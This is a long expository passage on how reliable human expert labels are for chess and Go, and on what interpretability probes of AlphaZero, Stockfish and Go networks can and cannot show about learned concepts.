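Players can try to resolve disagreements by discussing the position. *DELICHESS* (Zhu, Karadzhov and colleagues, 2026) records discussions among people recruited online who had passed a short chess test, so they were competent players but not masters. Each participant first chose among five moves in each of three positions. Groups of two to five then discussed the positions in a text chat, and everyone answered again privately. The data cover 107 sessions and 321 discussions, each of a single position.

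Move quality was measured by the reciprocal rank of the chosen move, which is 1 for Stockfish's best move of the five, 1/2 for the second best and so on. The average rose from 0.473 to 0.552, a gain of 0.079 (95% interval 0.051 to 0.108). Results improved in 157 discussions, stayed the same in 50 and got worse in 114.

Groups lost Stockfish's best move about as often as they recovered it. In 52 discussions, the best move began as a minority choice and ended as the group's most common answer. In 60, at least one participant began with the best move, but the group's most common final answer was a different move. The average still rose because the mean gain from a recovery (0.411) was much larger than the mean loss (0.174). In another 11 discussions, the group settled on the best move although nobody had chosen it at first.

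Growing agreement was a poor sign that a group was becoming more accurate. Among the discussions in which the leading answer gained support, 143 improved the result and 102 made it worse. Zhu and colleagues found that people who disagreed with the most talkative member were more likely to switch when that member had the best answer or gave more reasons. How much of the talking that member did had no clear effect. Groups also gained more when their members' initial answers differed more in quality. These are correlations across groups, so they don't show that a researcher could produce better labels by mixing strong and weak players.

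Anyone collecting expert labels should record each player's private answer before any discussion and keep it afterwards. The estimate that five masters would find the favoured explanation 90% of the time assumed independent judgments. If the five have talked, or have all read the same published notes on a famous game, they may agree more often than that estimate implies, and their combined answers may be less informative.

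The scale also matters. When Zhu and colleagues scored the same answers by Stockfish's raw evaluation in pawns, the average change was −0.94 pawns, with an interval from −14.8 to +12.9. A few tactical positions with enormous evaluations dominated the result. Average expert error in centipawns will have the same problem unless the measure limits the influence of decided positions.

### Comparing annotators and players with engines

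Agreement among experts is weak evidence of accuracy if they share the same mistakes. Researchers need an outside standard to measure accuracy, and for most positions that standard is an engine.

In the largest comparison of written assessments, *Evaluation Function Tuning via Ordinal Correlation*, Gomboc, Marsland and Buro (2004) took 649,698 positions, covering 1966 to 2002, from *Chess Informant*, a series of annotated games. An annotator had marked each position with one of the seven symbols for who stands better. The paper compared these symbols with the evaluations of Crafty, then the strongest open-source engine.

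Because a symbol has no size, they compared only the order of positions, using Kendall's tau:

τ = (pairs ordered the same way − pairs ordered the opposite way) / (all pairs).

Tau is 1 when two orderings agree completely and −1 when they disagree completely, and ties keep it short of both extremes. Searching seven half-moves deep, Crafty ordered 151.0 billion of the roughly 211 billion pairs of positions as the annotators did and 29.6 billion the opposite way. The rest were ties, which gives a tau of 0.58. Excluding ties, the annotators and Crafty agreed on which position was better for White in 84% of pairs.

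At a depth of one half-move, tau was only 0.21, and it rose with each additional half-move of search. So annotators' verdicts on the whole position resemble the result of a search more than an immediate impression, which matters when comparing them with a value head, since a value head does no search. The verdicts may also contain hindsight, because the annotators were writing about finished games. Crafty's evaluation was written by hand and much weaker than a modern network's, so the gap in tau between one half-move and seven would probably be smaller today.

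Most of those 211 billion pairs also compare positions from different games, and many of these positions differ greatly. A won position is easy to rank above a lost one, so agreement could be 84% over all pairs and still be much lower for pairs in which one position is marked "equal" and the other "slightly better", the range that tests a player's judgment of quiet positions.

Gomboc and colleagues also left out two common symbols, for "unclear" and for "compensation for lost material", because chess authors use them inconsistently. These are among the judgments a player would most want to compare with a network's. An annotator who writes "unclear" may mean that the chances are balanced, that the position is too complicated to assess, or that there was no time to analyse it. Only the first meaning corresponds to a number.

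Agreement with an engine should not keep rising indefinitely as the engine searches deeper. Gomboc and colleagues warn that the human assessments fall behind the deeper search in accuracy. Beyond some depth, a better engine might agree less with the annotators because it is right where they are wrong. A drop in tau could then mean that the engine is either better or worse.

*Intrinsic Chess Ratings* (Regan and Haworth, 2011) models playing strength from the quality of a player's moves, as judged by engines searching to high depth. Its formulas describe each player by two numbers, sensitivity and consistency. Regan and Haworth tested the formulas on large sets of tournament games by players with a range of Elo ratings, the standard ratings, which are based only on results. The method needs an engine far enough ahead of the best humans to act as a "relatively omniscient" guide.

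The computer scientist Jean-Marc Alliot applied the idea to world champions. *Ranking chess players according to the quality of their moves* (Friedel, 2017) reports that he analysed over two million positions from 26,000 games on a cluster of 640 processors and calculated expected scores between players of different eras. For instance, Magnus Carlsen would be expected to beat Vasily Smyslov, champion in the 1950s, by 57 to 43.

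These measurements indicate a player's strength better than a handful of annotated games could, but they are only indirect evidence about what the player says. Someone can play the best move for a mistaken reason, or understand a position well and then miscalculate. Conversely, Gomboc and colleagues recount that the team behind Deep Thought, the forerunner of Deep Blue, tuned its program on 868 grandmaster games and found that matching the grandmasters' moves was not the same as playing more strongly.

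Elo ratings are therefore a weak guide to whose labels to trust, because they predict results, which depend on calculation, opening knowledge and nerves as well as judgment. None of these studies shows how much better a grandmaster is than a club player at judging whether a king is safe. A researcher could measure this by asking players of different strengths the same yes-or-no questions about the same positions, without letting them move the pieces. Repeating some questions weeks later would show how often players contradict themselves.

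### When an engine decides which comments survive

Gomboc and colleagues used human assessments as the reference for tuning an engine. Recent datasets instead use an engine to select which human comments are good enough to include.

Kim, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Representation-Aligned Auxiliary Supervision for Language Model Adaptation*, collected about 25,000 annotated examples from classical chess books and online forums. They filtered the examples with text rules and a language model, and discarded annotations that contradicted an engine, such as those that called a blunder a good move, leaving about 10,000. They then split each annotation into single observations and dropped annotations with only one, which left 5,000 for training a commentary model. The paper doesn't report how many of the roughly 15,000 examples discarded in filtering contradicted an engine, so the total can't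 be used to estimate how often annotators and engines disagree.

Hebbar and colleagues also reject reference annotations that contradict the engine. The two papers share several authors, so they are not independent evidence of how widespread the practice is. The filtering makes sense for training a program to write commentary, which shouldn't learn to praise blunders. But it makes the labels unsuitable for testing whether experts and engines agree, or whether an engine is right, because it removes annotations that disagree with the engine.

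Take an invented set of 1,000 comments, each of which calls a move good or bad:

| | Expert right | Expert wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Engine right | 800 | 150 |
| Engine wrong | 30 | 20 |

The filter removes the 180 comments on which the expert and the engine disagree. This raises the share of correct labels from 83% to 97.6%, but the engine, which is right 95% of the time, now scores 100% against the remaining labels. The 20 mistakes that the expert and the engine share count as correct answers, and the filter has removed the 30 comments on which the expert was right and the engine was wrong.

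A different network tested on the 820 remaining comments would also benefit from the filtering, to the extent that it makes the same mistakes as the engine that filtered them. An AlphaZero-type network probably shares some of Stockfish's mistakes, given how Stockfish is now trained. If the network got one of the 20 shared mistakes right, its answer would be scored as an error under these labels.

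Discarding comments that the engine disagrees with can also bias concept labels. Suppose an annotator writes that White's attack is worth the sacrificed knight, but the engine prefers Black. The annotator may have overvalued the attack and still be right that White has one. Discarding the whole comment loses a valid positive example of "attack", and this happens most often where attacks fail. The remaining examples of "attack" would come mainly from positions where attacking works, so a probe trained on them could learn to detect a good evaluation instead. Its output would then correlate with the value head's output, which a researcher might mistake for evidence that the network uses the concept.

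An engine cannot check remarks such as "the knight belongs on d5", so they pass through the filter whether or not they are true. A filtered dataset therefore mixes checked and unchecked comments. Dropping annotations with a single observation adds another bias, because it changes how often each concept appears. Estimating how likely annotators are to mention king safety therefore requires the unfiltered collection.

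Filtered comments can still show which ideas experts mention when their verdict matches the engine's, and whether a language model covers those ideas. But they can't show how often experts are wrong, or whether experts ever notice something the engine misses.

Most of the measurements above depend on an engine in the same way. Regan and Haworth count a departure from the engine's preferred move as a loss of quality. Zhu and colleagues rank the five moves by a Stockfish search of 100,000 positions, which the fastest hardware completes in a tiny fraction of a second. Press and Golubev use Stockfish to determine which boards are favourable before any master sees them. The engine is almost always more accurate than a human, so these choices distort the averages very little. However, they matter for the rare positions in which a person is right and the engine is wrong, and a study of oversight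 depends on those positions.

Dataset builders could avoid most of the problem by marking comments that contradict the engine instead of deleting them, and recording the engine's name, version, search depth and score. A stronger or independently trained engine could then re-examine the disputed positions, and a tablebase could settle those with few pieces on the board. In the invented example, this would mean checking 180 comments to find the 30 in which the expert was right.

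## Probes trained on concepts that a program can compute

Researchers who define a concept in code avoid most of the problems of using annotators. The program labels every position, including those without the concept, and gives the same labels each time it runs. Producing a hundred thousand labels takes only computing time, and the researchers can choose equal numbers of positive and negative examples.

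Training probes on computed concepts leaves out what players mean by those concepts. Stockfish 8 computed king safety from the number and type of pieces attacking the squares around the king, the pawns sheltering it, and penalties for weaknesses such as standing on a wing without pawns. A grandmaster who calls the same king unsafe may have noticed that a knight can join the attack in four moves. A probe trained on Stockfish's number can show that a network encodes something close to that number, but this may not be what the grandmaster meant. Such studies omit concepts like initiative altogether.

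### 209 concepts at every layer

McGrath and colleagues took 93 concepts from Stockfish 8, all variants of 13 ideas, including material, mobility, king safety, threats, space and the total score. Most come in separate versions for each side, for the difference between the sides, and for the middlegame and endgame. The team wrote another 116 more specific concepts, such as whether a knight attacks two more valuable pieces at once, or whether the opponent could give checkmate immediately if the side to move passed. The positions came from 100,000 randomly chosen games in the ChessBase archive, with duplicates removed.

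Probing every layer at many points during a million training steps gives a grid of scores for each concept. The grid shows where in the network and when in training a linear formula can recover the concept.

A layer can't add information to the position, but it can put the information in a form that a linear formula can use. The grid includes three controls, which are the raw input, the random targets (which scored zero everywhere), and the network before training. Even random weights turn the 7,616 input numbers into 16,384 new ones, some of which may happen to be useful.

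For Stockfish 8's total score, r² was very low early in training, began to climb after 16,000 steps and levelled off at about 128,000. From 64,000 steps on, it exceeded 0.75 after ten layers. At 0.75, the probe's typical error is half the standard deviation of the scores. That is close for a formula applied to a network trained without human games, but it is far from an exact match. Many other concepts showed the same pattern, with low r² before about 32,000 steps and a steep rise over the first ten layers after that. A second training run produced similar grids, even though separate runs of AlphaZero can settle on different openings, such as the Berlin defence or its main rival.

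Probe accuracy for the threat of immediate checkmate kept rising through the whole network. Detecting such a threat requires considering a move the opponent has not yet made, so the network encodes at least one move of look-ahead without any search. Researchers can therefore also compare annotators' remarks about immediate threats with the network alone.

### Concepts that fade, and concepts that never appear

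In well-trained networks, three of the Stockfish concepts (threats, material and imbalance) were easiest to decode in early layers and much harder in late ones. Imbalance means bonuses for certain combinations of pieces, such as the bishop pair. McGrath and colleagues suggest that the network uses these quantities in intermediate steps and then either discards them or encodes them in a way that a linear formula can't recover.

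Pálsson and Björnsson (2024), in *Empirical Evaluation of Concept Probing for Game-Playing Agents*, built a case in which the second explanation is certainly true. They trained a network to compress a chess position from 768 numbers to 32 and then reconstruct it. During training, a linear probe on the 32 numbers got worse at detecting whether White had a queen. But this fact became easier to read from the reconstructed position, or was already perfectly readable there, so the 32 numbers must still have contained it. A small neural network used as a probe tracked the information much better.

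The results for material suggest another possibility. Stockfish's material score gives each piece a value that depends on the stage of the game, and after about 100,000 training steps, probes for this score became less accurate in late layers. McGrath and colleagues also wrote a simpler version that uses the usual textbook values. The difference between the two sides on that count became easier to decode with depth. The late layers evidently still encode who has more material, but in a way that matches Stockfish's piece values less closely. Probing for two definitions of the same concept is an easy way to check what a drop in accuracy means, but it requires definitions written as code.

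In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) probed a transformer that plays at grandmaster level without search, and they also found fading. Accuracy reached about 85% in early layers and dropped to between 50 and 65% by layer 15 of 18. They conclude that the late layers drift toward "alien representations". The compressed positions are a reason for caution about this conclusion. A neural-network probe did no better, but they had only 1,500 standard positions, which is few for training such a probe. Late layers also have to prepare the choice of a move, and by then a separate record of an outpost may no longer be useful.

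Probes predicted some concepts poorly or not at all from the activations of AlphaZero's network. Most of these concepts concern pawns, such as the number of pawns on the same colour of square as their own bishop. The probe is probably the cause. Its penalty drives most weights to zero, which helps when a concept depends on a few activations but hurts when it is spread over eight pawns. McGrath and colleagues give a similar example with queens. Suppose the network marks a capturable queen with an activation at the queen's square. A sparse probe may keep weights only for the squares where queens are captured most often, and so miss capturable queens on other squares.

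There is no r² threshold between 0 and 1 above which a concept counts as present. McGrath and colleagues put more trust in sharp jumps in r² between layers or training stages. The scores before and after a jump come from the same probe fitted in the same way, so the jump must come from a change in the network.

### From concepts to the value

A probe shows that a layer contains information about a concept. It doesn't show that the value head's number depends on it. To get closer to the value function, McGrath and colleagues turned the problem around and tried to predict v from the concepts:

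v ≈ tanh(w·c + b).

Here c is a list of concept values computed from the position, w has one weight for each concept, and b is a constant. The function tanh, which is also the last step of the value head, maps any number to a value between −1 and 1. Fitting finds the weights that minimize the average absolute difference between the two sides over 100,000 positions.

In the first version, c held only the differences in the number of pawns, knights, bishops, rooks and queens. Suppose the pawn's weight came out at 0.2 and the knight's at 0.6. Being a knight ahead would then give v = tanh(0.6) = 0.54, and being two knights ahead would give tanh(1.2) = 0.83. The second knight adds less because the player is already ahead. Dividing each weight by the pawn's gives piece values in pawns, here 3 for the knight.

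After 128,000 training steps, the piece values recovered from AlphaZero had converged towards the usual ones. *Assessing Game Balance with AlphaZero* (2020) had used a similar method to predict the results of AlphaZero's own games instead of v, and found values of 3.05 for the knight, 3.33 for the bishop, 5.63 for the rook and 9.5 for the queen. Nobody had given the program these values. Players' general claim that a rook is worth about five pawns therefore holds on average for a superhuman value function.

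Players' comments are mostly about departures from that average. In *PAWN*, Tang, Davulcu and colleagues (2026) define the value of a piece in a position as the change in Stockfish's evaluation when the piece is removed, and they train a model to predict it. The model values Black's bishop on g7 at 453 centipawns in one position, where a chain of White pawns blocks it, and a bishop on the same square at 950 in another, where it supports an attack. A model given only the type of piece and its square predicts 539 for both. An annotator who writes "bad bishop" about the first position is describing the gap between 453 and the usual figure, which a regression on piece counts can't represent.

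The second version of the fit used six of Stockfish's broader concepts, each divided by its standard deviation to make the weights comparable. According to the journal version of the paper by McGrath and colleagues, which pools three training runs, no weight differed reliably from zero before training. The weights for material and space did from 2,000 steps. Those for mobility, king safety and threats followed after 8,000 steps but grew substantially only from 32,000, about when probes began to find these concepts inside the network. The weight for imbalance was never more than marginal. Kramnik, the former world champion, saw only games between the different training stages and also put material before king safety. The timing for space is less certain because the preprint had described it as emerging late.

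These weights also help interpret the concepts that become harder to decode in later layers. Imbalance is hard to decode from the last layer and has almost no weight in predicting v, so the network may no longer use it by then. But Stockfish's material score also becomes harder to decode, and it predicts v strongly. How well a concept can be decoded from the last layer is evidently a poor guide to how much it matters for the value.

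### Why the weights are still correlations

This regression comes closer to the value function than any probe of a single layer. It tests the direction of an effect, which is what comments can best support. If safer kings were associated with lower values, something would be badly wrong with either the concept or the network. But the fit uses only the position and the final value, so the network could compute that value without ever computing Stockfish's king safety.

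Suppose the network's evaluation before the tanh is 0.5·A, where A is the network's own count of attacking pieces. Stockfish's king-safety score K has a correlation of 0.8 with A, and both have a standard deviation of 1. An ordinary least-squares fit of the evaluation on K alone gives K a weight of 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4. This weight is large, has the right sign and is stable across training runs, even though the network doesn't use K. If the researcher added A to the list of concepts, K's weight would drop to zero.

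The weights also depend on which positions are chosen. In games between people, a player with more material often has more mobile pieces as well, so these games provide limited evidence for how to divide the weight between material and mobility. Fitting to positions in which one side has sacrificed material for activity could divide it differently, even though the network is the same. McGrath and colleagues say that their methods show correlation, not causation. Finding out whether the value depends on a concept requires a separate kind of experiment that changes something in the network or the position.

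### What the largest errors had in common

McGrath and colleagues also examined the worst errors of the probe for Stockfish 8's total score at layer 10 of the fully trained network. They ranked the 30,000 test positions by the probe's squared error and looked at the top 0.05%, about 15 positions. In 12 of these, the probe's prediction favoured White more than Stockfish's score did, and in all 12 Black's queen could be taken.

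The probe's prediction can differ from its label in the middle of an exchange. Suppose Black's queen has just captured White's, and White can recapture. White is nine points behind in material, but recapturing makes the two sides level. Stockfish 8's evaluation function counts the pieces currently on the board, so the label heavily favors Black, while the probe, which reads AlphaZero's activations, predicts a less extreme score.

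The probe's answer is a more sensible judgment of who stands better, but it is scored as an error when r² is calculated. The label doesn't really represent Stockfish's assessment either, because Stockfish searches further whenever an exchange is under way, so its evaluation function doesn't need to anticipate the recapture. AlphaZero's search may stop halfway through an exchange, and McGrath and colleagues think its network has to compensate by looking ahead somewhat itself. If so, the two engines would reach the same assessment of the position and differ only in how they divide the work between evaluation and search.

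The pattern is unlikely to be chance, because a queen that can be taken is rare outside an exchange. The team also reports that this was the first combination of concept, layer and training stage it tried, and that it did not adjust the cutoff. It adds that the outliers lie close together in the network's activations. It is less certain that the network foresees the recapture. The probe is one linear formula for all positions, and it may give White a fixed bonus whenever Black's queen can be taken. A deep Stockfish search of the 12 positions could test this. If the activations reflect the position after the exchange, the probe's predictions should lie closer to the searched scores than to the labels.

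The same procedure would work for expert comments. If a probe's output for "unsafe king" differs from strong players' judgments mainly in positions without queens, the program's definition of the phrase probably differs from the players'. If the disagreements have nothing in common, they are more likely to be noise. McGrath and colleagues expect most errors to be simply failures of the probe, especially for simple concepts that leave little room for opinion, such as whether both sides have a rook or queen on the same open file.

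### One engine with two evaluation functions

AlphaZero and Stockfish 8 differ in nearly every way, so it is hard to trace a disagreement between them to one cause. For a few years, Stockfish allowed a cleaner comparison because it contained both a neural network and the old hand-written evaluation. In *Unveiling Concepts Learned by a World-Class Chess-Playing Agent*, Pálsson and Björnsson (2023) ran both of Stockfish 14.1's evaluations on 100,000 positions and tested how well the hand-written concepts predict each.

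They measured a concept's contribution by its Shapley value, which is the average gain in r² from adding that concept to a linear formula, over all the orders in which the concepts could be added.

| Concept | Neural evaluation | Hand-written evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Material | 0.412 | 0.573 |
| Winnable (how hard the endgame is to win) | 0.187 | 0.147 |
| Passed pawns | 0.055 | 0.045 |
| Imbalance | 0.040 | 0.076 |
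| Mobility | 0.023 | 0.035 |
| King safety | 0.019 | 0.086 |
| The seven other concepts together | 0.013 | 0.038 |
| Sum | 0.749 | 1.000 |

The Shapley values should add up to the r² of the full formula. For the hand-written evaluation they add up to 1, because that evaluation is the sum of the concepts. For the neural evaluation, the paper states that the concepts explain less than half of the variation, but the Shapley values add up to about three quarters. The paper does not reconcile the two figures. By either figure, the hand-written concepts leave a substantial part of the network's evaluation unexplained.

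This doesn't contradict the r² above 0.75 that McGrath and colleagues found for AlphaZero, and it wouldn't even if the networks were the same. Their probe predicted Stockfish's score from the network's activations, whereas this formula predicts the network's score from Stockfish's concepts. A network can contain nearly everything in the old evaluation and much more, so a study that reports only how well concepts can be decoded will miss whatever else the network represents.

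King safety contributes less than a quarter as much to the neural evaluation as to the hand-written one in the same positions. A researcher could easily conclude, wrongly, that the network gives king safety less weight. Pálsson and Björnsson examined positions in which the two evaluations gave opposite sides a clear advantage. The hand-written code often exaggerated the danger when a rook or queen could attack the king immediately, and the network evaluated the attacking chances more realistically. They conclude that the network evaluates king safety well, using a different method, but they base this on their reading of selected positions and give no count. Even so, a low score for the program's version of king safety can't be taken as a low score for the player's version.

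The network also recognised forks, mating attacks and pawns about to promote without any search, whereas the old evaluation depended on search to find them. This is relevant to the 12 queens because Stockfish's network encodes threats even though its search follows exchanges to the end and the network has no policy head. AlphaZero's tendency to stop searching mid-exchange may be enough to make a network look ahead, but it isn't necessary.

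### Has the probe learned the concept by itself?

Keeping a probe simple limits how much it can learn by itself, but doesn't show how much it did learn. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, devised a way to estimate this for part-of-speech probes on language models. Their control task gives each word in the vocabulary a random tag, which stays the same wherever the word occurs. Because the tags are random, a probe can succeed only by memorising the tag for each word. *Selectivity* is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task.

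A linear probe reached 97.2% accuracy on real parts of speech and 71.2% on the random tags, a selectivity of 26.0 points. A probe with one hidden layer reached 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5 points. The two are about equally accurate on real parts of speech, but the second could have learned almost any labelling. Selectivity can also change which layer looks better. The model's first layer was 0.6 points higher than the second on accuracy but 5.4 points lower on selectivity.

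Control tasks remain a standard baseline, and a recent review, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), presents them as one. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) criticises their design because a word such as "love" can be a noun or a verb in real language but has a single tag in the control task. Pure memorisation is therefore the best way to solve the control task, which makes it an odd baseline for a task that depends on context. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) proposes scoring probes by how compactly they allow the labels to be encoded, which needs less tuning of the probe.

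The random targets used by McGrath and colleagues are a weak test of whether a probe computes a concept itself. A probe trained on language can memorise a word's random tag and reuse it when the word recurs, but chess positions in a set without duplicates don't recur, so no probe, however powerful, can predict the random number attached to a new position. The score of zero does rule out some mistakes in the procedure, such as test positions leaking into the training data. McGrath and colleagues guard against a probe that computes the concept itself by keeping the probe linear and sparse, and by comparing the results with those from the untrained network.

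In *Evaluation Beyond Task Performance*, Lovering, Forde and colleagues (2022) adapted selectivity to Hex, a game in which each player tries to connect two opposite edges of the board. They rearranged the cells at random, in the same way for every board, and ran the scrambled boards through the network. The scrambled boards contain the same information but lack the patterns that matter in Hex. If a probe does as well on them as on the real boards, its accuracy owes little to the network's knowledge of the game. Concepts in the AlphaZero-style Hex network had high selectivity, particularly patterns that win the game immediately.

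A control similar to Hewitt and Liang's would assign a random value to each of the 64 squares and label every position with the value of the square where White's king stands. The same squares recur across positions, so a probe can memorise their values. If it predicted these values as well as it predicts king safety, its success with king safety might come only from memorising typical king positions. Scrambling the board would match Hewitt and Liang's control less closely, and it would produce impossible positions, with pawns on the back rank and both kings in check.

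### Confounded concepts

Selectivity doesn't show which concept the network encodes. For example, a sample of 1,000 positions might have an unsafe white king in half and a safe one in the other half, with queens still on the board in 450 of the unsafe positions and 200 of the safe ones. A probe that detects only the queens would be right in 450 + 300 = 750 cases, an accuracy of 75%, or 0.5 on the scale where guessing scores 0. It would do equally well on new positions from the same kind of games. McGrath and colleagues acknowledge that held-out test data can't expose such a confounder, because the confounder is in the test data too.

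The remedy is to choose positions where the rival explanation fails. If queens were on the board in the same share of safe and unsafe positions, the queen detector would be right half the time. Lovering and colleagues did this for Hex. Their negative boards have the same number of pieces as the positive ones, but the pieces that form the pattern are scattered. Matching is easy for computed concepts because a program can sort millions of positions by any feature it can calculate. However, matching helps only with confounders the researcher has thought of.

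Some concepts can't be separated even in principle. McGrath and colleagues give the example of a queen pinned to its king. Moving the queen out of the way would remove the threat to capture it, but would also put the king in check.

### Does a high score mean that the concept matters?

A network may encode a concept clearly but make little use of it. In a 2024 study, Pálsson and Björnsson measured how useful six concepts are to the Stockfish 15.1 network. For each concept, they deleted every training position in which it was present, trained a new network on the rest, and had it play 9,000 games against a network trained on all the positions.

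| Positions removed from training | Loss of strength in Elo points |
|---|---|
| Only one side has a queen | 31.6 (±3.8) |
| Only one side has the bishop pair | 21.7 (±3.6) |
| Only one side has two rooks | 11.7 (±3.4) |
| Only one side has two knights | 10.0 (±3.8) |
| One bishop each, on opposite colours | 6.7 (±3.3) |
| Exactly five pawns on dark squares | 1.8 (±3.3) |

The last concept was designed to be useless, and the network performed no worse without it. The bishop pair was about twice as valuable as the knight pair, consistent with what chess books teach. But probes on the ordinary network decoded the two with nearly the same accuracy, so nobody could have told from the probe scores which mattered more.

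Across the six concepts, a linear probe's accuracy correlated at 0.69 with the loss in Elo, and a neural-network probe's accuracy at 0.73. The best predictor, at 0.92, was the drop in the neural-network probe's accuracy between the ordinary network and the one trained without the concept. Subtracting the accuracy on an untrained network, a common baseline in probing studies, made no real difference. These correlations are very uncertain because they rest on only six concepts. By the usual approximation, the 95% interval is about −0.3 to 0.96 for the correlation of 0.69, and about 0.4 to 0.99 for the correlation of 0.92. The results for bishops and knights are stronger evidence than any of the correlations against inferring a concept's importance from a probe's accuracy.

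The loss in Elo can also be far smaller than a concept's contribution to the evaluations of a finished network, because retraining measures only what a network loses when it never sees certain examples. A network that had never seen a position with a queen on only one side lost just 32 points, although a queen is worth about nine pawns. It valued the queen about half a pawn lower than the other networks did, so it must have learned most of the queen's worth from other positions.

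## Probes trained on what players wrote or labelled

Nobody has written a program that detects sente, so a probe for it needs labels from players. Tomlin and colleagues took their labels from 458,182 comments on 9,524 full-size Go games reviewed through the Go Teaching Ladder, which ran from 1994 to 2016. The reviewers ranged from amateurs to professionals, and each only had to outrank the player under review, so some of the labels come from people well below expert level.

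### Thirty words from Go reviews

Tomlin and colleagues took Go terms from an online glossary and kept the 30 that occur most often in the comments. For each term, they labelled a position 1 if its comment contains the term and 0 if not. They added 60 control words. Half are the most frequent words in the comments, such as "the" and "move". The other half, such as "hope" and "defending", occur about as often as the Go terms.

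They probed two networks that predict moves. One learned to imitate the moves in 228,000 games and reached about 1900 Elo on an online server, the level of a strong amateur. The other, ELF OpenGo, is an open-source program trained by reinforcement learning, like AlphaGo Zero (AlphaGo's self-taught successor). It is far stronger, and only its results are evidence about networks that play better than their annotators. For each word, the team fitted a linear probe at every layer and reported the AUC of the best layer.

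| Label | Rough meaning | Imitation network | ELF OpenGo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pincer | Attack on a stone approaching a corner | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| Joseki | Standard local sequence | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| Fuseki | Opening | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| Ko | Repeated capture and recapture | 0.80 | 0.86 |
| Wall | Stones in a row | 0.70 | 0.74 |
| Atari | Threat to capture | 0.69 | 0.73 |
| Overplay | Move that is too aggressive | 0.64 | 0.70 |
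| Sente | Initiative | 0.63 | 0.66 |
| Force | Demand an immediate answer | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| Average of all 30 terms | | 0.68 | 0.70 |
| Average of four patterns found by rule | | 0.96 | 0.98 |

A program found the four patterns in the last row (cuts, eyes, ladders and walls) on the board. "Wall", "eye" and "cut" are also among the 30 terms, so the same network has scores for both kinds of label. In ELF OpenGo, the patterns averaged 0.98, while mentions of the three words scored 0.74, 0.73 and 0.65. The network clearly encodes the patterns, so most of the gap probably comes from when reviewers choose to mention them. An AUC of 0.66 for "sente" is therefore poor evidence that the network barely encodes sente. "Force" scores even lower, partly because it has everyday meanings unrelated to Go.

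Tomlin and colleagues could have measured part of this distortion by counting how often reviewers write "wall" when the program finds one, but they don't report such a count.

The two networks' scores correlate at 0.97 across words, although the networks differ in architecture, training and strength. The most likely explanation is that a word's score depends more on how reviewers use it than on what either network has learned.

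High scores are also hard to interpret. Pincers, joseki and fuseki belong mainly to the opening, when there are few stones on the board. If reviewers spread their comments evenly over the first 200 moves of a game but write "fuseki" only during the first 50, a probe that only counts stones will reach an AUC of about 0.87, slightly better than the actual probes did. Comparing only comments from the same stage of the game would remove this shortcut.

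The control word "opponents" scored 0.89 in ELF OpenGo, higher than every Go term except "pincer". Tomlin and colleagues suggest that this is because some control words correlate with particular Go concepts. No feature of the board corresponds to "opponents", so a probe can predict a word well without detecting a concept of that name.

As a group, though, the Go terms were significantly easier to predict than the control words. They were also easier to predict from the trained imitation network than from the same network with random weights, so the probes must use something the network learned.

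Tomlin and colleagues did not show whether it affects an evaluation, because they studied move prediction and did not test a value output. Their closest result to an evaluation concerns "overplay", a verdict on a move. The score for "overplay" was 0.64 in the weaker network and 0.70 in the stronger one. They mention playing strength as a possible reason for the difference but could not confirm it, since the two networks also receive different information about the board.

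### Chess labels that describe the best move

Lomasov and colleagues used labelled positions instead of free text. Most came from the Strategic Test Suite. According to jomega, in *Strategic Test Suite (STS)*, the suite has 100 chess positions for each of 15 themes, and Dann Corbit and Swaminathan Natarajan designed it for programmers who wanted to test an engine's grasp of strategy. Lomasov and colleagues chose six of the themes, including knight outposts (strong, secure squares for a knight) and control of the centre.

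A theme in this suite describes the move that solves the position. In the release note for the knight positions, *STS (v3.0)* (2009), Natarajan, writing as "swami", says the solution can be a knight move to the centre, to the opponent's weak squares, or back to find a better route. A position can therefore have the label "Knight Outposts" because the best move is a retreat. In *STS (v12.0)*, Swaminathan (2010) says the label "Center Control" requires a piece to move to the centre and excludes pawn moves.

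Engines also influenced which positions got a label. Natarajan proposed about 190 knight positions, and Corbit kept 100, each after hours of engine analysis in which at least two engines chose the same best move. Some positions came from annotated grandmaster games and most of the others from games between engines. The labels are human, but they cover only positions where engine analysis in 2009 supported the human's idea.

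*Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues, 2024) describes the network that Lomasov and colleagues probed. Given a position and a legal move, the network outputs a probability for each of 128 ranges of winning chances after that move. To play, a program runs the network on every legal move and picks the one with the highest expected winning chance. The program reached a blitz rating of 2895 against people on Lichess.

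The network is a value function that scores moves, and it learned from Stockfish 16's evaluations instead of from self-play. Stockfish's own network had learned from an earlier version of Stockfish that used human heuristics. Human concepts in the network trained on Stockfish 16 could have come from those heuristics, so finding them there is weaker evidence of what strong play requires than finding them in AlphaZero.

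### The fall on Chess960

Lomasov and colleagues also made a second set of 240 positions to test whether the probes would still work when memorised openings were of no use. The positions came from strong games of Chess960, a form of chess that starts with the back-rank pieces in random order. Players rated above 2200 Elo labelled them, with 40 positions for each theme.

The next table gives the accuracy of two of their probes after training on standard chess. One is the concept vector, a sparse direction in the activations along which positions with the concept should score higher than positions without it. The other is an ordinary logistic regression.

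| Theme | Concept vector: standard | Concept vector: Chess960 | Logistic regression: standard | Logistic regression: Chess960 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advancing the a-, b- and c-pawns | 83.3% | 76.5% | 77.0% | 72.5% |
| Advancing the f-, g- and h-pawns | 84.6% | 75.8% | 77.2% | 70.4% |
| Control of the centre | 77.2% | 72.9% | 70.6% | 69.2% |
| Knight outposts | 83.6% | 72.4% | 79.6% | 67.9% |
| Open files and diagonals | 78.3% | 71.3% | 72.9% | 63.3% |
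| Pawn play in the centre | 85.7% | 74.6% | 81.8% | 72.6% |

The abstract gives the fall as 10 to 20%, but across all themes and probes it ranges from 1.5 to 11.7 percentage points. Every score fell, so the fall is probably real, but its size for any one theme is uncertain. If the test used 40 positions with the concept and 40 without, an accuracy of 75% would have a margin of error of nearly 10 points.

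Lomasov and colleagues conclude that the network relies on memorised patterns, but the two sets differed in more than the starting arrangement. Different people labelled the Chess960 positions, and they may have used the theme names differently. The network also plays Chess960 much worse, close to amateur level by Lomasov and colleagues' account. Because they recorded its activations for the move it chose, a probe for a label that describes the best move could fail when the network chose a bad one, even if the network had detected the outpost.

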